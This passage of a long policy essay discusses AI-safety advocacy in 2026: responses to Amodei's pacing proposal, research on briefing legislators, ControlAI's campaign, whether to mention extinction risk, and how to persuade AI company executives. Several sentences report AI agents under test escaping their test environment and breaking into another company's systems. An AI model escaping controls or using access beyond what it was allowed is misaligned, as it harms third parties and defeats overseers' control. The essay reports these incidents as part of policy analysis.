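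Amodei's essay is closer to the pause letter because he wanted slower progress soon. He dropped the named threshold, the six months and the immediate stop, but he added a demand for permanent outside access to a company's training as well as its finished models, which the 2023 signatories had not asked for. At a single company the two demands could coincide, since a developer that stops training for three months to correct a fault is doing what was called pausing in 2023 and pacing in 2026.

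### Those who rejected the new frame

The word "pace" might reassure someone who fears a complete stop, but not someone who fears that slowing down means losing a race. President Trump told a reporter the day before the essay appeared that "It's going to be fine" and that his main worry was falling behind China, according to Common Dreams. Afterwards he said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Johnson also gave the race as his reason and added that industries can "self-regulate".

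Amodei had tried to answer this objection in advance. He argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. The argument did not persuade Trump or Johnson, and it irritated the Chinese government, which, according to Alberto, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

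Vice President Vance objected instead that the companies building the most advanced models already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, The Week reported. Answering him requires explaining why a company that fears its own product might keep building it, which more evidence about China's position would not do. The employees had already offered the explanation that no company wants to slow down alone while its competitors carry on. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said that companies needed no permission to slow down and that legal liability already made misbehaving models expensive. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and may help little if the damage is very large.

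Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna rejected the frame for the opposite reason. They accepted the danger Amodei described but thought his remedy was too weak. Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" rather than "ease up on the gas pedal". He wanted a pause on advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Khanna said Amodei "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a stop to self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability for developers whose systems break the law.

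Others objected to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Asking "how fast should we go?" instead of "should we stop?" does leave out "who decides?", and legislators may care more about that than about the other two questions.

### From October to December

After Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in late September, the disagreement shifted to what pacing would involve. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that developers would find it hard to agree on any of them.

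In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. It still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea. One measure would be perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that labs use different data, and that a company can make a model more capable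 after its initial training without changing the perplexity measured then. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a start date.

His proposal resembles the pause letter in that both set a limit developers may not exceed while safety work catches up. The 2023 signatories set the limit at GPT-4 and the wait at six months or more, while Pachocki didn't specify the limit and tied lifting it to a result rather than a length of time. An advocate listening only for the word "pause" would have missed how close one of the largest developers had come to the idea.

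thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted a clearer answer from Amodei on 2 December: would he favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined? If he would, his objection is about China. If he wouldn't, it is about giving up AI's benefits, or about his belief that companies can build it safely. These call for different replies, and advocates could usefully put the same question to any official who cites China.

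Trump still opposed broad restrictions after the Democrats' victories in November. "Pace" had brought public stances and some voluntary commitments from company leaders, but no binding limit on the speed of AI development.

### Why the company leaders changed

The dates give advocates only limited support for concluding that the better word won. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had discussed a voluntary slowdown with rival labs at a staff meeting before Amodei's essay. The essay therefore can't have given him the idea, though the July letter might have helped. The demand also became milder at the same time as the word, so the signatures don't show which change people liked.

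The summer's incidents explain the urgency better than they explain the idea. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the employees published their letter, and Amodei named it as one of his two reasons. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic also said its research from that month pointed to a need for tools to pace development.

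Faster progress fits these dates better, and it is the danger the employees described. But Amodei and Pachocki disagree about its cause. Amodei thinks the main cause was AI's help in building new models. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. Either account could have made a company leader more cautious, but a speed limit on self-improvement would do much less to slow the progress Pachocki describes.

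Karpf emphasises commercial interest. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and had not delayed its plan to go public, and he thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Altman had commercial reasons too. He said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would help maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI was also short of computing power, so it had less to lose by slowing down.

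Some of Amodei's later positions don't fit the commercial explanation well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite. Still, he risks little by taking these positions until there is a bill to fight over.

Better evidence could separate the explanations:

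- **Wording:** Researchers could randomly show company staff or legislative aides a proposal labelled "pause" or "pace", and separately vary whether it asks for a six-month stop or only for preparation. If "pace" wins more support for the same demand, the word matters.
- **Incidents:** Dated drafts and internal messages would show whether support rose before or after each company learned of the July breach. If incidents are the cause, support should also fade after a long quiet spell.
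- **Faster progress:** Support should follow companies' private measurements of automation and be highest among the people who see them.
- **Commercial interest:** The leaders should abandon pacing when it costs them something, for instance when a limit would bind their own company first or delay a share sale.

For now, faster progress and the incidents seem to explain more than the wording does. The letter's mild demand probably helped people act on a worry they already had, which is closer to amplification than to transformation.

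### The test rule for someone who fears losing a race

An advocate facing Johnson's objection should probably avoid the word "pace" as well as "pause", because both make speed the subject. The test rule sets no speed, and a developer can work on its next model while the testers check the current one. The advocate can move from the race to the test in four steps:

1. Accept the goal. The United States has good reasons to want to stay ahead of China, and arguing about this would turn a disagreement over one bill into a disagreement over the listener's whole outlook.
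2. Ask what winning requires. A country that builds a powerful system first but cannot direct it has not gained much.
3. Show that control can fail, with an incident the listener can check.
4. Compare the delay with the lead.

The second step addresses the belief that "whoever wins AI wins", which leaves the least room for agreement. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which each side weighs the advantage of winning against the harm from losing control. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the situations in which an agreement makes sense for both sides, and this belief assumes the largest possible advantage. The model doesn't measure how large the advantage really is, but it shows why an argument about the length of a test may fail while the audience holds that belief.

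The fourth step is to calculate how much testing would shorten the lead. Suppose the tests take 30 days and American companies lead by six months. If work on the next model continues during each test, the delays don't accumulate. Every release comes a month later than it otherwise would, so the lead falls to five months and stays there. A model that fails its test would cause a longer delay, and a company that learns from customers before building its next model would also lose more time. If the true lead is only a month, a 30-day test uses up all of it.

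Evidence about the lead therefore matters, and much of it comes from interested parties. Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but it also campaigns for the chip controls that protect that lead. Having more chips also does not guarantee better models. An estimate from an intelligence agency that the listener already trusts would be more persuasive.

With those steps in place, the advocate might say:

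"I want America to stay ahead of China too. But being first won't help us if the system ignores the people running it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into another company. This bill would have an independent body check each new model before release, and the company would have to fix any that failed. It could keep building the next one while it waited."

The last sentence is true, and it will disappoint some of the advocate's allies. A company that can keep building can also keep using an untested model for its own research, which is the danger the employees wrote about in July. The test rule would not remove that danger, so an advocate who wants to limit automated research will have to ask for that separately.

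## Briefing legislators, and whether to state the extinction claim outright

British MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems and can rarely research AI. In her first account of briefing parliamentarians for ControlAI, García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of them knew AI mainly as an occasional help with simple tasks, such as writing a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An advocate who believes that AI could cause human extinction has to get these people's attention and then decide whether to tell them about that risk.

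### Stories, expert facts and clicks

The best direct evidence on what gets legislators' attention comes from a field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). In late 2021, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, sending each office one of six messages at random. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the messages. Some told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The frame also varied, with some emails stressing technological competition and others ethics.

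The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, and the researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one among legislators of both parties.

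These are relative increases, so their practical value depends on how many offices respond to the control email, which neither the abstract nor the later summary gives. If 2% respond, a 34% rise brings in less than one extra office per hundred. If 17% respond, it brings in about six. The 17% comes from a different experiment, reported in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), in which state legislators answered 17.3% of human-written emails styled as constituent letters. A think tank's webinar probably draws fewer responses than a voter's letter.

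The experiment measured attention, the lowest level of adoption, rather than support. A legislator might open the story about Williams to defend the police, and a staffer might attend a webinar to find out what the think tank will ask for next. The control email was also a weak comparison, because it offered a link to an organisation's website rather than something to read about AI.

The 2021 date also matters, because ChatGPT did not yet exist and few legislators had a settled view of AI. A story that interested both parties then might now divide them. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* later used a survey of 129 state legislators to study whether the parties' early agreement would last.

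Personal stories seem to help on other technical subjects. Brennen (2025) reports in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* that emails about research on substance use drew more engagement from policymakers if the sender wrote about having used substances personally. A similar email about the test rule would come from someone who had watched a model fail a safety test. But neither team tried a message about extinction, so their results don't show whether advocates should mention it.

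### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

Adam Zelizer measured something closer to support. As a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a Southern state legislature, and in 2015 he arranged to brief 76 legislators. He had prepared one-page reports on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator. Each briefing took about 15 minutes.

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that legislators cosponsored, or publicly put their names to, 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. His *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Niskanen Center, 2022) puts the difference at about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. One of the bills, which would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarships, was easy to like but failed because it cost money.

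Briefings can also reduce support. One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which the briefing criticised. The sponsor later corrected the error, but the legislators Zelizer had briefed were still 17 percentage points less likely than the others to vote for the bill. This result comes from a single bill, but it is relevant to advocates deciding whether to mention a proposal's weaknesses.

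According to *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), the briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, but not unlikely supporters. An advocate who can get only a few meetings should therefore probably start with legislators who lean towards the test rule but know little about it.

In 2016, Zelizer returned to the same legislature to find out whether the information spread. Most legislators there shared an office suite with a colleague, usually a friend and never a member of the other party. He pooled the two years and compared legislators with those who had not been briefed on a bill and had no briefed officemate. A briefing alone raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points, and a briefed officemate alone raised it by 3.5 points. Both together raised it by 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two.

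Political scientists call this cue-taking, which means adopting a position because a trusted colleague holds it. In Zelizer's data, it occurred almost entirely on bills that reached the floor. An officemate's briefing added 8.6 points on those bills, compared with 0.3 on bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to ask a colleague when they have to decide, so an advocate who briefs legislators months before a vote may see little effect on their colleagues until the vote approaches.

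In the same Niskanen Center episode, Christian Fong describes finding a similar pattern in the US Congress. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. This is a good reason to brief committee members first.

The least encouraging result for AI safety advocates comes from a smaller part of the 2016 experiment, in which an advocate from a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings. *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that the advocate's briefings raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points and the caucus staffer's by 4.4, after adjustment for the mix of bills and legislators. The standard errors were 3.6 and 3.7, so the two could easily have been equally effective, or both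 ineffective. But the larger effects in the pooled results came from briefings by an insider whose caucus had endorsed none of the bills, whereas AI safety advocates are outsiders who want something from legislators.

Advocates who brief legislators on AI also compete with industry lobbyists. Four technology companies employed 299 federal lobbyists in the United States in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. In the state Zelizer studied, none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so the legislators probably heard little about the bills in the study from anyone else.

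### How ControlAI's campaign works

ControlAI runs the best-documented attempt to brief legislators on extinction. It began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and about three of its staff work on the campaign full time. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Cold contact.** The advisers first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so they began writing to everyone. García Martínez follows up again and again when she gets no reply, and some parliamentarians have thanked her for it.
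2. **A briefing.** Usually two advisers attend, for about 45 minutes. They explain that developers train AI systems on data rather than programming each behaviour, which is why a system can deceive its users although no engineer wrote it to do so.
3. **A request for a public stance.** The advisers ask the parliamentarian to support a short campaign statement.
4. **Introductions.** They ask which colleagues might be interested, and for an introduction if a colleague is hard to reach.
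5. **Parliamentary action.** Supporters ask questions, speak in debates and propose amendments.

The request helps the advisers tell interest from politeness. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting has wasted their time, so García Martínez ignores compliments and looks for actions, such as a signature or an offer to host an event. Asking for something specific also helps the listener. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and she now brings up the next step earlier.

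She also looks for the belief behind a refusal. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, instead of repeating the warning.

The first ten supporters were the slowest to recruit and took the most work, because nobody wanted to be first. Numbers then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began to introduce their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. One would expect this pattern from Zelizer's results. But García Martínez points out that other things changed at the same time, including a scandal over sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from colleagues' example.

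By spring 2026, the campaign had reached the last step. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence, and on 18 March a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it and 11 MPs co-sponsored it, according to lgonza and a co-author, who assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum in May. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when they wrote.

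### Why supporters divided by briefings is not the success rate

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. These figures don't establish that over 70% of the people she briefed signed, because one counts briefings and the other counts supporters.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | May 2025 | Lawmakers who supported the campaign after meeting García Martínez |
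| 140 introductory briefings | September 2024 to February 2026 | 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only |
| Over 100 supporters | February 2026 | Everyone who had signed, with or without a briefing |
| 125 supporters | 5 May 2026 | The same, after more than 160 meetings |
| 48.5% | May 2026 | The share who signed among those who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI |

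Some supporters signed by email, and others signed in person before the meeting started. Constituents' emails, which ControlAI makes easy to send, produced an estimated five to ten signatures. These people count as supporters, but they don't belong in a rate meant to measure the effect of briefings. If the 48.5% rate had applied to the 126 parliamentarians briefed by February, briefings would account for about 61 signatures and other routes for around 40.

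The rise from one in three to almost one in two doesn't prove that the pitch improved, because later listeners could see that dozens of colleagues had signed, and some met ControlAI on a supporter's recommendation. If 48.5% is an average for the whole campaign, the success rate in later meetings must have been even higher, which fits either explanation.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. Andrea Miotti (2026) of ControlAI writes that the campaign started with cold outreach to all British lawmakers, most of whom never took a meeting. Those who did were presumably more curious or worried about AI, or more willing to give their time, than those who didn't. The campaign has won over about half of the lawmakers who were willing to listen, but its signatories make up about 9% of all parliamentarians by lgonza's count. Both figures are respectable for a small organisation, but only the second takes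 into account the lawmakers who didn't take a meeting.

ControlAI also had no comparison group. It didn't randomly assign some parliamentarians to hear about extinction and others to hear about, say, cyber-attacks, so nobody knows how many would have signed after a milder pitch, or how many would have signed a milder statement.

lgonza and the co-author tried to fill this gap by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They disclose a conflict of interest, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI won 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year.

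If one counts only MPs, however, ControlAI recruited more slowly than the People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on EU membership. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, while ControlAI had around 46 after 16 months. ControlAI's result is still impressive, because it lacked the famous backers and popular cause that the People's Pledge had. But all eight campaigns were about other subjects, so comparing ControlAI with them can show that it recruits quickly, but not that mentioning extinction is the reason.

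### What the signatories agreed to

Before the campaign began, ControlAI showed its statement to several staffers and MPs. They told García Martínez that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." More than 100 parliamentarians have now signed it.

The statement the parliamentarians signed is milder than it first appears. Its opening sentence mentions extinction, but only to report the 2023 extinction statement by scientists and company heads. A parliamentarian can endorse that report without believing that AI could kill everyone. The signatories also declare that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", a strong claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, which is about the safest criticism of the government that an MP from the governing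 party can make.

lgonza and the co-author rate the commitment as high, on a scale that runs from adding one's name to a routine parliamentary motion to publicly backing specific legislation, which can put a career at risk. That is fair for the first few supporters, who risked looking foolish. The hundredth risked much less. In either case, signing the statement doesn't oblige anyone to vote for a particular bill, spend money or defy a party whip.

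The supporters also have little control over the government's plans. ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers and peers, while the AI industry focuses on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that this compares different kinds of access, and that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Still, a public stance from 125 parliamentarians is the third step on the ladder of adoption, and most of the people who could take the fifth step were meeting with the industry and its allies instead.

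The British statement does not call for a ban, although ControlAI wants one. García Martínez writes that the advisers began to argue for prohibiting superintelligence as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. The campaign was therefore frank about the danger from the start but began with a modest request. Whether to mention extinction is a separate decision from how much to ask for, though people arguing about candour often conflate the two.

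ControlAI has been blunter in the United States. On its page about its American work, it calls for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence and declines to support measures that don't address extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres. In about nine months, its American team briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. In Britain, nine out of ten introductory briefings were with the parliamentarians themselves. Congressional staffers can pass on a message but can't take a public stance for the member, so the British sign-up rate is a poor guide to what will happen in Congress.

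### The case for saying it

Advocates who favour candour argue that the risks legislators hear about determine which policies they will support. Miotti thinks countries will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if their leaders understand what it could do. A legislator who has heard only about deepfakes has no reason to support an international agreement that would forbid companies to build their most profitable product. An advocate who wants such an agreement will eventually have to raise the extinction claim, and the legislator may then wonder why the advocate didn't mention it earlier.

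Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected to the vague wording of the employees' letter on pacing, also argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an advocate mentions extinction with visible embarrassment, the listener concludes that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. If the advocate treats it as a serious danger that many scientists recognise, the listener is more likely to do the same. This is plausible, although a confident manner would also help someone making an unfounded claim. The effect would explain why some advocates find the subject impossible to raise while others raise it every day.

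Stating the extinction claim outright could also create common knowledge. Suppose 50 legislators privately worry about extinction and each believes the others would laugh. If advocates use only softer language, none of the 50 will learn that the others are worried too, but they can find out from a public list of names. ControlAI's growth after the first few dozen supporters is what this argument predicts, though the deepfake scandal could have produced the same growth.

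García Martínez's experience also suggests that advocates overestimate the risk of being dismissed. Akash Wasil, who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, said many staffers were open to discussing catastrophic risk. Both people chose to have these conversations, and neither account covers the offices that didn't reply. But both accounts describe real meetings, whereas the staffers who warned ControlAI against using the word "extinction" were guessing.

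When two or three people object to a message, García Martínez changes it if the point is minor, but asks for much more evidence before giving up a central one. This is sensible, but an advocate who is certain of a message can use the rule to ignore every objection, so it helps to decide beforehand how many objections would be enough to drop a central point.

### The case for starting with something smaller

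Philip Trippenbach and his colleagues would not open with the extinction claim, nor would Engagious, and the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the same case in its title. They may all accept the claim, but they disagree with ControlAI about when to make it.

Their evidence comes from members of the public, and legislators differ from the public in ways that could favour either side. Legislators have to defend their positions to voters and journalists, which makes a strange claim riskier for them. But they can also spend 45 minutes with an adviser and a list of eminent signatories, an opportunity survey respondents don't have.

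Advocates have limited access to legislators, and an office that decides an advocate is a crank may not reply again. It may also be less receptive to the next AI safety group that writes. ControlAI's own figures would not show this damage, because people who find a message absurd tend to respond politely or say nothing. An organisation that plans to work with the same committee for ten years has more to lose than one that wants to raise the alarm this year.

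The best argument for leaving out the extinction claim is that the test rule doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible can still want an independent body to check whether a model helps criminals hack into hospital systems. If an advocate rests the case on extinction anyway, an opponent can attack that premise, which is the most disputed one, and make it seem that the whole case for the bill has failed. Advocates of a modest measure are usually wise to use only the claims they need to support it.

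The same argument favours stating the extinction claim outright when advocates want a stronger law. Cyber-attacks and unsafe chatbots might justify testing, fines or a recall, but they could hardly justify a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. To support a ban, a legislator needs to believe that people could lose control of superintelligence and that the result could be irreversible. Much of the dispute therefore comes from advocates wanting different laws, since ControlAI needs the extinction claim to justify a ban but a group that wants only the test rule does not.

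There is still disagreement about groups that want both, which might seek the test rule this year and a prohibition later. Starting with the smaller measure could build trust and give the government a team of competent testers, or it could let legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. British parliamentarians moved from supporting regulation to calling for a prohibition, some within about a year. But they had heard about extinction from the beginning, so this doesn't show that legislators who start with a narrower worry will also come to support a prohibition.

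### Choosing an emphasis and hiding an aim

No advocate can explain everything in 15 minutes. Leaving something out is dishonest only if it gives the legislator a false idea of what they are agreeing to. This is easiest to see by comparing three advocates who all support the test rule and fear extinction.

The first advocate tells a defence committee that the rule would keep attack tools away from hostile states. She believes this, it is a good reason for the rule, and the bill will do what she described. She has chosen which of her reasons to emphasise. If a committee member later learns that she also worries about extinction, he may be surprised, but he has no reason to regret his vote.

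The second advocate wants AI development to stop. He supports the test rule because he expects to help write a test that no advanced model could pass, yet he assures the committee that most models will pass. Everything he says about hostile states is true, but he is hiding his aim, and the committee would be voting for a ban without knowing it.

The third hopes that the rule will work as described and also sees it as a first step towards prohibiting superintelligence. This case is harder. The bill is what it seems, and legislators know that lobbyists usually come back for more. But a member who publicly supports the rule may not want to appear in a campaign for a ban, and she can't weigh that risk if nobody mentions it. The advocate should tell her before she signs. Telling her would take one sentence, and if his organisation publishes its aims, an industry lobbyist will probably tell her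 anyway.

Proxy campaigns raise the same problem. An advocate who only wants to slow AI down could join a protest against data centres and talk about nothing but water. The concern about water may be justified, but the other protesters would reasonably expect their ally to be satisfied if the company found another way to cool its machines. ControlAI avoids this problem by refusing to support data centre moratoriums, although its stated reason is that they don't address the extinction risk.

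García Martínez has a practical objection to tailoring: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Legislators compare notes, and an advocate who has told them different things will lose all their support. She also advises advocates to work out which parts of a policy they can't give up and to be open about it. For the test rule, they can't give up the independence of the testers, though the length of the test may be negotiable.

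Candour also means saying how likely one thinks extinction is and acknowledging that many experts disagree. An advocate who puts the chance at 5% but announces that AI "will kill us all" misleads the legislator as surely as one who denies any concern.

Choosing an emphasis stops being acceptable when a legislator asks directly. If a member who has heard only about cyber-attacks asks whether this is really about the end of the world, an advocate who fears extinction might answer:

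"Partly, yes. I think there's a real chance that AI could kill everyone, and some of the scientists who developed it agree, though many others don't. You can vote for this bill without deciding who's right, because a model that helps people break into hospitals should fail the test either way. But my organisation also wants a ban on superintelligence, and we'll be back to ask you about that."

The last sentence may lose the advocate a vote. The legislators Zelizer studied also became less supportive when they heard about the drafting error, which they were entitled to know about.

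## Persuading company leaders

A chief executive can have a model tested without a vote, while a legislator who accepts the case for the test rule still needs a majority. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Executives can act faster than any parliament, but they can also withdraw a promise quickly and without a vote.

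Acting alone is riskier for an executive than for a politician. An MP who signs a statement risks some embarrassment, but a company that holds back a model for three months may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait, leaving it less money for its next model.

Executives also answer to investors who want returns, board members who have legal duties, and staff who can leave. Staff have unusual influence at a frontier developer because few people can do the work and a rival would gladly hire them. An advocate who can't reach the chief executive may be able to reach one of these groups. At OpenAI, for instance, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings of one outside assessment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

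### How employees raise a concern with top management

Management researchers use the term "issue selling" for employees' attempts to get senior managers to notice a concern and act on it. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) starts from the fact that top managers have little time and attention. It places issue selling early in decision-making, before managers have decided which problems they will consider. Issue selling therefore aims first to get their attention, the lowest step of adoption.

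Employees often judge whether leaders will be receptive before they raise an issue. In *Reading the wind* (1997), Dutton, Ashford and colleagues found that middle managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs of a good time to do so. A safety researcher has such an opportunity when their boss has just praised caution in public, and an outside advocate can help by supplying evidence and a draft proposal in time.

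Employees usually make a business case because they believe management will respond to it best. In *The Money or the Morals?*, Mayer, Ong and colleagues (2019) compared economic and moral language in attempts to interest managers in social issues, such as protecting the environment, expanding health care and curbing poverty. They ran a series of surveys and an experiment, according to the Center for Positive Organizations' *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*. Retrofit Magazine reports that they questioned more than 400 US employees.

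Moral language was more influential than business language, especially when the employee tied it to the company's own values and mission. Slides hosted by Ethical Systems (2016), apparently from an earlier stage of the research, report five studies in which the business case had no effect and the moral case helped only sometimes, and was most persuasive when it fitted the organisation's values. The researchers think the moral case works because managers expect to feel guilty if they do nothing.

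None of this research concerned AI. Employees in the surveys also chose their own arguments, so they may have used moral language mostly with managers who were already receptive. The experiment reduces this problem, but persuading a manager to spend time on a volunteering scheme is very different from persuading a chief executive to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

The finding still suggests that advocates could try quoting the company's own promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about AI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and an employee could read that line aloud in a meeting about a release date. But a mission can also justify racing. If executives believe their company is more careful than its rivals, they may see staying ahead as a duty, and an appeal to conscience will then make them hurry.

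### Arguments for a company that builds AI

Liability is the easiest argument for a company's lawyers to understand. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An executive can want to avoid another such incident without having any view on extinction.

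But a court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the expected cost to shareholders is at most $10 billion, because they can't lose more than the whole company. Liability therefore discourages ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes. Insurance is limited in a similar way, because policies have a maximum payout. An insurer could require an independent test before it covers a model, much as it might require sprinklers in a warehouse, but insurers set prices from past claims, and no AI catastrophe has yet produced any.

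An advocate can instead point to the security of the company's own systems. An AI agent that gets around its controls is already inside the company, near its code and trade secrets. John Strand, who runs a security firm, calls models going rogue "an actual business risk" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A company that fixes this problem gets most of the benefit itself, so it has reason to act even if its rivals do nothing. But executives can use the same concern to keep outsiders away, because anyone with enough access to find a dangerous fault could also leak how the company trains its models.

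Customer trust influences AI companies partly through purchasing decisions. A hospital can't test a frontier model itself, but it can refuse to buy one that no outside body has examined, and a supplier will notice a lost contract sooner than a petition. However, buyers mostly ask about failures that would harm them, such as wrong answers and stolen records, and a hospital has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

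All three arguments rely on harm coming back to the company. An argument from moral duty also covers harm to other people, which makes it the natural one for catastrophic risks, but a company that waits alone can still lose customers to its rivals. The fifth argument addresses this problem: if every frontier developer has to pass the same test, no company loses customers to a rival that skipped it.

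### Why a persuaded executive may still not act

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model. Each can test it thoroughly, which takes months, or rush it out. The table gives their payoffs in made-up units of profit, with A's first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A rushes** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to rush or test. If B tests, A gets 10 by rushing and 8 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 5 by rushing and 2 by testing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 5, even though each would get 8 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

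Now suppose an advocate persuades A's chief executive that rushing endangers the public, and she counts that as a loss of 2.5. If B tests, rushing is now worth 7.5 to her, less than the 8 she gets by testing. But if B rushes, rushing is worth 2.5 and testing only 2, so she will do whatever she expects B to do. Even if the advocate persuades B's chief executive to the same degree, both companies may rush because neither trusts the other to test.

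A rule with a penalty solves this. If a regulator fines any company 4 units for rushing, even an executive who cares only about profit will test, because testing then earns 8 rather than 6, or 2 rather than 1. The advocate's work on the two executives still helps, because they now need a penalty of only slightly more than 0.5 and have a reason to lobby for the rule.

A commercial lead helps too. If company A is far enough ahead that its payoff from testing alone is 4 instead of 2, its chief executive, once persuaded, will test regardless of what B does.

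Real companies differ from A and B in several ways. There are more than two of them, and some are in countries where a domestic fine would not apply. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so one can reward another's patience. And executives may overestimate how reckless their rivals are, since "they would do it anyway" is comfortable to believe.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the game fairly well. While Amodei was calling for slower progress, his company was speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This could be hypocrisy, though it is also what one would expect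 from a chief executive who wants everyone to slow down but won't do it alone. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

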